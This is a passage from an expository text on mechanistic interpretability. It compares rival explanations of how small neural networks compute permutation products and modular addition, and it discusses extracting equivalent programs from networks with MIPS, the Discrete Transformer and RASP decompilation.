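Each hidden unit i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and fires if the sum is positive. An explanation has to describe the numbers l, r and u, and show why the score is highest when z = xy.

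### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). If we put three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes that movement. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

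They proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. The input weights look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden units multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. The output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹ for each answer z.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when z = xy. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three reflections and −1 for each of the two rotations.

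Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except for the sign. They explained its computation using cosets. The permutations 123 and 132 form a subgroup, meaning that multiplying them always gives one of the two. Multiplying both by a fixed permutation gives a coset. This subgroup has three cosets, {123, 132}, {213, 231} and {312, 321}, which group the permutations by where they send the first object.

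In this explanation, a typical hidden unit tests one fact about the product xy, such as whether xy moves the first object to place 3. That happens only if y moves the object to the place from which x moves things to place 3. Suppose the unit gives the three places the values 1, 0 and −1. It takes the value of the place from which x moves things to place 3 and subtracts the value of the place to which y moves the first object. If the two places match, the result is 0 and the unit doesn't fire. If the unit fires, they don't match, so xy doesn't move the first object to place 3. If it doesn't fire, the places may still differ, because a negative result also leaves the unit inactive.

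Nine such units, one for each starting place and destination, are enough for three objects. When x = 213 and y = 132, three of them fire. Two rule out places 1 and 2 for the second object, and one rules out place 2 for the third. The second object must therefore go to place 3 and the third to place 1, which leaves place 2 for the first, so the answer is 231.

### Evidence that fits both

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from a network trained to multiply permutations of five objects. The network's scores correlated with the traces of two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one, which together explained 84.8% of the variance. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries of these representations' matrices. The hidden layer contained ρ(xy), the matrix of the product, although it made up only 11.3% of the variance in the units for the four-dimensional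 representation. Removing ρ(xy) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the rest did not hurt performance.

The nine units show why the first kind of evidence doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a firing unit subtracts its value from the scores of the answers it rules out and adds half its value to the others. For x = 213 and y = 132, we get:

| Answer | Trace | Score from the nine units |
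|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| 132 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 213 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 321 | 0 | −1 |
| 123 | −1 | −1 |
| 312 | −1 | −1 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, though each unit compares only two places. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that two permutations share.

The input weights are ambiguous for a similar reason. If a unit's value for y depends only on where y sends the first object, and the three possible values average to zero, then that value is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(y). A researcher looking for matrix entries will therefore find them even in a unit that tests for cosets.

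The matrix explanation, however, gave no reason to expect hidden units whose values are nearly constant on the cosets of a subgroup, because the trace, though a sum of matrix entries, is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. Stander and colleagues studied 128 networks that multiply permutations of five objects and 100 that multiply permutations of six. In over 99% of the hidden units, the values varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most of these units they were almost constant within each coset. When the researchers removed the units that did not fit this pattern from the 128 five-object networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

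They also intervened on the networks, and the results agreed with their predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one that contains only zero, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table gives the average accuracies:

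| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the weights for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace max(0, t) with the absolute value of t | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention made the loss much smaller, which the matrix explanation did not predict. This had seemed to be especially strong evidence for cosets, but the intervention also made the loss smaller in the addition networks. Testing the addition networks is the kind of control that the last section recommended for interchange interventions, and it shows that passing these tests was only weak evidence for cosets. The interventions could still have refuted the coset explanation if they had turned out differently.

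### A description that contains both

Wu and colleagues found that each side had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. Their explanation uses sets of vectors that the matrices only permute. For the triangle, these are the three arrows from the centre to the corners, since every rotation or reflection moves corners to corners. Each hidden unit has two of these arrows, b and b′, and a fixed direction a, and up to scale its weights are

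l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The nine units above are an example. The values 1, 0 and −1 are the positions of the three corners along a suitable direction a, and u gives the rule for subtracting and adding scores. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights must have the form shown here for l and r if they are constant on cosets and are also a sum of matrix entries from one irreducible representation (one that does not split into smaller ones).

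The coset explanation did not specify the place values. It allowed values such as 2, 1 and 0, whose average is not zero, so it could not explain why the weights belonged to a single representation. The matrix explanation did not specify how the hidden units multiply. The unified explanation adds that every pair of arrows has a unit, or several units that split the computation, and that all these pairs use the same direction a.

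It also explains why networks in the first paper, by Chughtai and colleagues, learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 arrows for the first representation and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit takes 25 and 100 units respectively.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Their program takes the network's weights and a description of each unit's role, and calculates a percentage of input pairs on which the network is certain to be right:

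1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the runner-up.
3. For each input pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On these pairs, the real network must also prefer the right answer.

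A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the program compares the idealised network with the real weights.

The unified explanation makes the second step faster because, under it, an answer's score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Every input pair therefore produces the same set of scores in a different order, like the six scores in the table for three objects, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once. For a group with n elements and a network with m hidden units, checking every pair takes time proportional to mn³, while the proof takes time proportional to mn².

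On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the results were:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not reported |

Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the matrix explanation, but they report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

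The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the unified explanation, either because the direction a varied between units or because some pairs of arrows were missing. For the 55 that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so without attempting the proofs, the researchers might have believed that they understood all of them. The share of networks that did not fit was similar for permutations of four objects (48%) but higher for the even permutations of five (78%).

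A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to translate it into a program themselves and acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions where it left details open. The threefold reduction in time also excludes the work of finding each unit's role, for which they ran an automated procedure several times per network and kept the best result. Checking all 14,400 pairs takes about two seconds, so the proof is useful here for testing the explanation rather than the network. A later case applies such exhaustive checking to extracted code.

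A high guarantee also does not show that an explanation is unique, because the program only proves accuracy. But a rival explanation could not get a high guarantee from this program just by giving the same answers. Its idealised network would also need weights close to the real ones, which excludes many rivals that would pass a test on outputs alone.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo a fixed number raises the same question in a simpler group. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Networks trained on this task usually place the numbers on a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this pattern a robust regularity. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found clearly circular arrangements in only about a third of their one-layer transformers.

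They described two algorithms that start from such a circle:

- **Clock:** the network adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplying their coordinates, since cos(s + t) = cos s · cos t − sin s · sin t.
- **Pizza:** the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and doubles its angle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 0.5, and twice 0.5 is 1.

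The clock is the matrix explanation applied to this group, with rotations as the matrices. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, but with one circle it fails on numbers at opposite sides, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

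For numbers modulo p, with w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza formulas are both highest at the right answer, except where the pizza formula's extra factor is zero. Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added perfectly modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which reads equally from every position. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

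They also developed two measurements that can classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It should be close to 100% for the pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. It should be low for the pizza.

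| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The first measurement uses the network's internal vectors, but the second needs only the scores. The two networks can therefore be told apart by their scores, though not by their final answers alone. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks changed from pizza to clock, and some seemed to combine both.

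### Are they really two algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 dispute this contrast. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one general plan. In this plan, each hidden unit responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and the network combines several circles to single it out. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

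In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and analysed the inputs to all hidden units that use the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the filled disc produced by adding two points on a circle. A clock would have produced only the edge of the disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with both kinds of attention, showed similar patterns.

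This is good evidence that the supposed clock networks are much more like pizzas than their name suggests, but it does not show that the two kinds are identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier measurements of gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, neither was always enough to distinguish the two kinds. The distributions of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly, with a distance of 0.775 between them (0 means identical), compared with 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The researchers also report that some hidden units in the networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends on a + b, as in the clock. They interpret this as attention doing a small part of the multiplication.

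Whether the two kinds of network use one algorithm therefore depends partly on which differences count as irrelevant, and McCracken and colleagues did not decide that in advance. They first expected networks to use exact cosets, as in the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. They widened the definition when they found units that did not fit. The wider definition covers more networks but distinguishes fewer algorithms. They conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. They cite the coset explanation of permutation networks as support, but do not address the gaps that Wu and colleagues had found in it.

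## Equivalent programs extracted from one kind of network

Researchers analyzed the permutation and modular addition networks by hand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this work for small recurrent networks and turned the networks' algorithms into Python code. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and then an output from the new hidden state.

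MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) trains networks of different sizes on a task and keeps the smallest one it can find that solves it. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing the outputs. If the hidden states form tight clusters, MIPS labels each cluster with bits, and if they lie on a regular grid, it labels each point with whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Symbolic regression then finds short formulas for the rules, and MIPS puts them into a Python loop.

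MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, but this proof does not show that the program matches the network.

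Labelling the same hidden states differently can give different but equivalent programs. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can number the states 1, 2, 4 and 5, but it could also start from 0 or count downwards. The program that MIPS produced for a running total starts with a = 884, subtracts each input from a, and outputs 884 − a. A program that starts at 0 and adds each input describes the same network equally well. When MIPS labels states with bits, it tries every possible labelling, 24 for two bits and 40,320 for three, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

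Michaud and colleagues also present two programs extracted from one network that adds up the last five inputs. In the program MIPS produced after simplifying the weights, five variables store the last five inputs, and the output is their sum. Without the simplification, the program contains lines such as b = b − c − d − e + x + 480, and the output is 483 − d. Tracing its variables shows that e stores the previous input plus the input from four steps back. Each variable in the second program is a weighted sum of those in the first, plus a constant. If we treat such changes of coordinates as irrelevant, the two programs count as one explanation.

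### A transformer designed for extraction

MIPS needs separate states to label, so it fails when a network stores information in continuous values. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem and extends the approach to transformers by changing the architecture. Its Discrete Transformer builds on the design in *Learning Transformer Programs*. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a different method to extract programs from transformers without such a redesign.

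An ordinary transformer adds the results of every layer into the same vectors, where they overlap. The Discrete Transformer stores each result as a separate named number, such as V0 or V1, and never overwrites it. Each attention head copies one number from one position. Tiny neural networks called arithmetic blocks do all other calculations, and each block usually takes two of the named numbers and produces a third. The final output is a weighted sum of the named numbers.

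Choosing one variable or one position is all-or-nothing, so gradual training cannot adjust the choice directly. During training, the heads and blocks therefore read weighted mixtures. A setting called the temperature controls how mixed they are, and Zhang and colleagues lower it from 10 to 0.1, a procedure known as annealing. By the end, nearly all the weight is on a single choice. The extraction then has three steps:

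1. Compare each head with two patterns. It may always read from a fixed number of steps back, or it may read the largest or smallest value among the most recent ones.
2. Record each arithmetic block's inputs and outputs, and have PySR find a formula that connects them.
3. Start from the output and replace each variable with its definition until only the inputs remain, ignoring variables with negligible weight. The result is a Python program.

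### Exclusive-or worked by hand

One task was to report the parity of the last two bits, which is their exclusive-or. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, the extracted program is:

V0 = x
V1 = y (copied by the first head)
V2 = y (copied by the second head)
V3 = 3.57 · (V0 − 0.41) · (V1 − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56·V3 + 0.17·V0 + 0.07·V1 + 0.10·V2

Multiplying out the third variable gives V3 = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01. Multiplied by −0.56, this contributes −2.00xy + 0.82x + 0.82y + 0.01 to the output. The remaining terms add 0.17x and 0.17y, so the total is

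0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

Apart from small differences from printing the coefficients to two decimal places, this is x + y − 2xy, which is exclusive-or when x and y are bits.

The simplified formula hides the fact that both heads fetch the same bit. Only the sum of their direct weights, 0.07 + 0.10, affects the output, so weights of 0.17 and 0 would work equally well. The arithmetic block could also have read V2 instead of V1. But this particular network uses the two heads differently, as we can see by setting each head's result to 0 in the program:

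| Previous bit, current bit | Complete program | Without the first head | Without the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1 | −0.01 | 1.10 | −0.11 |

After rounding, the program still works without the second head, but without the first it is wrong whenever the previous bit is 1. Readers therefore need the raw code to find out which head matters, though the simplified formula is enough if they only want to know what the network computes.

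### Arithmetic that the blocks do not perform

The program multiplies V0 by V1, but the block it describes instead takes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple function such as max(0, t), and adds up the results. The block receives only four different pairs of bits, and the product formula matches its output on all four. Many other formulas would also match, as with exclusive-or on bits.

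The program for AND makes the difference clearer, because it contains a division:

V5 = 0.19 · (3.28 · (V0 − 0.49) / (V1 − 0.52) − 3.06)

Together with the other terms of the output, this gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four pairs of bits, to within 0.01. The formula divides by zero at V1 = 0.52, but the block's output is finite for any finite input. The formula uses division because PySR's default operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with no logical operations.

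The language matters in the same way for cumulative addition modulo 3. MIPS, which has a remainder operation, produced (a + b) % 3. The program from the Discrete Transformer adds two fractions with the sum of a and b in their denominators. It returns the right remainder for every sum from 0 to 4, but for a sum of 5 it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. Using either formula to predict what the network does beyond the data is a guess.

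The architecture makes some parts of an explanation much easier to identify than others. Annealing leaves each block with definite inputs, which a researcher can read from the weights. But the researcher has to infer the formula for what happens inside a block solely from examples of its inputs and outputs, sometimes only four.

### Two ways to find the larger number

In another task, the network had to return the larger of the last two numbers. The usual solution fetches the previous number y with a head and compares it with the current number x in an arithmetic block. After the same kind of expansion, the program is approximately

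y + max(0, x − y)

If y is 3 and x is 7, this gives 3 + 4 = 7. If y is 7 and x is 3, it gives 7 + 0 = 7.

Zhang and colleagues then removed all the arithmetic blocks and retrained the network, which solved the task with attention alone. Its heads attend to the last two numbers and copy the larger one, so no calculation is needed. Two heads do this identically, and their output weights, 1.07 and −0.07, add up to 1.

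These programs give the same output for every pair of numbers, so outputs alone can't distinguish them. But when x is larger than y, the head in the arithmetic program still reads y, while the heads in the attention program read x. The attention weights therefore show which program a network uses.

### Two recurrences for a spring

The spring task uses a simple simulation of a weight on a spring. At each step, a push x_t and the pull of the spring change the weight's velocity, and the velocity changes its position y_t. Because the velocity before the step is y_(t−1) − y_(t−2), the new position is

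y_t = y_(t−1) + (y_(t−1) − y_(t−2)) + (x_t − y_(t−1)) = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t

The network receives the pushes and the earlier positions and normally learns this recurrence. MIPS extracted the same recurrence, with arbitrary constants added to its variables, from a recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues next prevented the network from using the last two positions, y_(t−1) and y_(t−2). The retrained network used a different rule:

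y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)

The standard recurrence, applied one step earlier, gives y_(t−1) = y_(t−2) − y_(t−3) + x_(t−1). Substituting this for y_(t−1) in the standard recurrence cancels the two y_(t−2) terms and leaves the new rule.

Zhang and colleagues call the two recurrences mathematically equivalent, but the derivation assumes that the earlier positions also obeyed the spring's law. Suppose there are no pushes and the last three positions were 1, 0 and 0. The standard recurrence then predicts 0, and the new one predicts −1. A real run could not contain this history, because the position after 1 and 0 would have been −1, but an experimenter could still feed it to both networks. Since the programs only copy and add numbers, each network should still follow its program on this input, as long as the heads keep reading from the same places.

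The ambiguity has the same source as the one with the soliton, an expression that is zero on all the data. For the spring, it is

H = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + y_(t−3) − x_(t−1)

Subtracting H from the standard recurrence gives the rule that the restricted network learned.

A network can end up with such an alternative even if nobody blocks the standard one. Another task simulates an object that moves freely apart from the pushes it receives, with the standard recurrence y_t = 2y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t. The program that Zhang and colleagues extracted without any such restriction expands to approximately

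y_t = 1.5y_(t−1) − 0.5y_(t−3) + x_t + 0.5x_(t−1)

This is the standard recurrence minus half of the expression y_(t−1) − 2y_(t−2) + y_(t−3) − x_(t−1), which equals zero for this task. It has four terms instead of three and is just as accurate on real trajectories.

### What chose the program

Zhang and colleagues trained a new network after removing the blocks, so the two programs for the maximum describe different networks and are not rival explanations of one. The same is true of the two spring recurrences. In each pair, the two networks work differently. The task and its data stayed the same, so the change in architecture determined which program the network learned.

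Even a correctly extracted program may not describe another network that learned from the same data. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the training settings or initial weights can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. The program is also weak evidence about how the data arose. A physicist who knew only the restricted spring network might conclude that the next position of the weight on the spring depends on where it was three steps ago and not on where it is now.

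Zhang and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage because it lets researchers steer the network towards a form of program that suits their field. That is useful when several forms are equally acceptable, but steering the network towards one form provides no evidence that it is the true one.

The architecture also affects the length of the code. The program for adding the last two numbers had 22 lines when the network had one layer, one head and no arithmetic blocks. It had 123 lines when the network had four layers, each with eight heads and eight blocks, partly because several heads fetched the same number. In a network with four layers, each with four heads and four blocks, a penalty on the size of the output weights cut the program for this task from 78 lines to 22. Such a penalty cannot remove every duplicate, because it is the same for weights of 0.07 and 0.10, which occur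 in the parity program, as it is for weights of 0.17 and 0.

### Where extraction failed

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. For the other four, the table shows the root mean squared error of the program and of the networks in training.

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's error | Networks' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 67% | 0.469 | 0.469 |
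| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Checking for balanced parentheses | 98% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | 99% | 0.149 | 0.158 |

MIPS solved binary addition but failed on the other three tasks. The similar errors in the last two columns suggest that the Discrete Transformers had not fully learned these tasks, and that the programs reproduced their mistakes. If so, the extraction may have worked, since an accurate explanation of a network that divides badly should reproduce its wrong answers. However, errors of similar size are not necessarily the same errors. Comparing each program's outputs with its network's one by one would show whether they are.

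Zhang and colleagues note that their architecture may need more layers for longer sequences when a task requires a running memory. This probably explains its trouble with parentheses, since the network has to track how many are still open and its earlier outputs show only whether they were balanced. The network solved cumulative parity, which is easier because the previous output contains all the information it needs about earlier inputs.

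The tasks also favoured the method. Zhang and colleagues took most of them from the MIPS benchmark but left out those whose rules PySR's general operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes. For nonlinear tasks they added operators such as max(0, t), which appears in the program for the maximum. The high success rate therefore applies to cases where the researchers already knew that the hypothesis language contained a correct program. With an unfamiliar network, nobody would know this beforehand, and a formula that fits a block's recorded inputs could still be using a substitute for an operation the language lacks, as the program for AND does with division.

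## Short programs recovered from ordinary transformers

The Discrete Transformer yields code because researchers designed it to, and only when the hypothesis language contains suitable formulas. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) avoid both conditions. They translate the weights of small transformers, built and trained in the ordinary GPT-2 way, into a program that gives the same outputs, so their hypothesis language contains at least one correct program, though it may be millions of lines long. They then shorten this program as far as they can while keeping most of the outputs the same.

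### A language built like a transformer

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). It has three main operations:

- **Select** compares positions in a text and marks the pairs that meet a condition.
- **Aggregate** averages a value over the selected positions.
- **Elementwise operations** change the value at each position without looking at the others.

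Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to the MLPs, the small networks that follow the attention heads in each layer. To reverse the text "hey", for example, select pairs position 0 with position 2, position 1 with itself and position 2 with position 0. Aggregate then fetches the letters from those positions, which gives "yeh".

Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, decompiled RASP (D-RASP). Its select operation gives each pair of positions a score, and aggregate turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as attention does. Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Every program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos", which record the token at each position and the position's number. Another operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

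One of their networks learned to name the most frequent letter in a text. In words, the program recovered from it has three lines:

1. a1 = the average of "token" over all positions so far
2. scores = a1, ignoring special markers such as the start of the text
3. prediction = the token with the highest score

For the text "obro", the average contains twice as much of o as of b or r, so the prediction is o.

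### From weights to sixteen million lines

A transformer of this kind first represents position i by the vector E·t_i + P·p_i. Here t_i and p_i are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token or the position, and E and P are learned matrices. An attention head scores a pair of positions with two more learned matrices, Q and K:

score(i, j) = (E·t_i + P·p_i)ᵀ QᵀK (E·t_j + P·p_j)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, because either the token or the position at i can combine with either the token or the position at j. Each term becomes one select line. The term that combines the two tokens uses the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so we can look up how strongly one token reads from another.

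This form also removes the ambiguity about rotations that Elhage and colleagues pointed out. Rotating the internal vectors changes E, Q and K, but the rotation cancels in EᵀQᵀKE, so this table stays the same.

Layer normalisation prevents this translation. Before each operation, a transformer subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replaced the divisor with a constant trained to keep the outputs close to the originals. They proved that the translation is exact if this replacement makes no difference, but in practice it makes some, so the program describes a slightly altered copy of the network.

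The program grows quickly with the number of layers because each head can pass on every variable it reads. With four heads per layer and each MLP split into parts that take one input each, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its heads needs 4 million select lines (2,000 × 2,000) to compare them all. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer network translates into 56 lines and a four-layer network into 16,201,616, but both programs simplify to the same three lines.

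### Cutting the program down

To find out which lines matter, the researchers give each connection in the network an adjustable gate. Closing a gate replaces the value that flows through the connection with a constant, so this is a kind of intervention. Training then looks for gates and constants that minimise

(difference from the original outputs) + λ · (number of open gates)

A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program. The researchers first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then expand only what is left into separate variables, so they never write out all 16 million lines.

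They measure accuracy by the match, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the original network at every scored position. They count decompilation as successful if some program reaches a match of at least 90%, and they report the shortest such program.

Next, they try to replace the remaining matrices with named primitives from a library. One matrix might become "k == q", which selects positions with equal values, and another "k == q−1", which selects the previous position. They try the primitives in a fixed order and accept the first one or combination that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match. If none does, they push the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

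People still have to do much of this work. Primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. One program recognises balanced parentheses nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens seen so far and passes the result to an MLP that no primitive could replace. The researchers inspected sample inputs and concluded that the MLP allows another opening parenthesis if fewer than four are open. Like the formulas for the Discrete Transformer's arithmetic blocks, this rule is an inference from inputs and outputs.

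### Which networks have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as length-generalising if it answered correctly at least 90% of the time on the longer inputs. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying. The others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and the network had to list the symbols that could come next.

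| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This pattern supports a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted form of RASP solves the task. Later work made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. A trained network may not use a short program even if one exists, but the decompiled programs provide some evidence that networks do use them.

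Taken literally, the C-RASP version has an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can check whether a string with at most 50 a's has an even number of them, but transformers fail to generalise on this task. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the length of the program. Their upper limit on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the maximum number of a's. Checking whether a string has more than k a's takes a much shorter program. The limit for this task grows only polynomially with k, and networks generalised much better on it in the paper's experiments.

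The link between generalising and decompiling also has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings, none generalised, but two could be decompiled. Decompilation failed on five formal languages even though the networks generalised. One was the set of strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four, on which the network was perfect up to 150 tokens. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in all five cases. These networks may run short programs that this method cannot express, so a failed decompilation is weak evidence that no short program exists.

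Six networks performed almost perfectly on short inputs but poorly on long ones. The researchers could decompile three of them when they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For the other three, replacing the divisor in layer normalisation still removed nearly all of the match.

### How the copying program works

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. The recovered program consists entirely of named primitives, apart from a final adjustment that favours the end marker when nothing else scores highly:

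1. s1 = select the previous position
2. a1 = aggregate "token" using s1
3. s2 = select positions where a1 equals the current token
4. a2 = aggregate "token" using s2
5. scores = a2
6. prediction = the token with the highest score, after the adjustment

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23. The variables are then:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
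|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| a1 | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

At the separator, a special rule makes the program start with the first number. When the current token is 23, the only position where a1 equals 23 is position 3, where the token is 6, so the program writes 6. It then looks for a position that follows a 6 and finds the 9. After 9, it finds only the separator, and the adjustment makes it write the end marker.

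Researchers call this mechanism an induction head. They had already found it in language models and proposed that transformers use it to copy lists without repeats. The pipeline recovered it automatically.

### What the weights rule out

Another program could copy the same lists by position. If the list has n numbers, this program reads the token n positions back. At position 7 in the example, it reads position 3 and writes 6, as the first program does. The two programs agree on every list without repeats, so no test within the domain can distinguish them by their answers.

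The two programs would give different outputs on a list that repeats a number, such as 14, 23, 14, 9. After writing the first 14, the program that reads by position writes 23, while the recovered program finds two positions that follow a 14 and gives 23 and 9 equal scores. But the training data contained no such lists, so the network's output might match neither program.

The weights provide better evidence. In the recovered program, s2 compares tokens with tokens and does not use positions. With every other connection closed, the network still gave the same answers on 92% of inputs. Reading by position cannot explain those answers, because the pruned network lacks the connections for it.

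This advantage over behavioural tests matters even more for longer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether two C-RASP programs agree on all inputs. So no general formula can calculate, from the sizes of two programs, an input length up to which testing them would be enough. This is true even of programs with only two levels of nested counting. With fixed-precision arithmetic, such a length exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the programs.

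D-RASP is subject to the same limit, because Huang and colleagues proved that a large part of it can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The limit means that no tool can succeed on every program, but automatic model checkers can still succeed on many. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses them to verify particular C-RASP programs.

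A program derived from the weights also has to account for the whole computation, whereas one fitted only to attention patterns leaves out what the heads copy and what happens to it afterwards.

### How choices come back in

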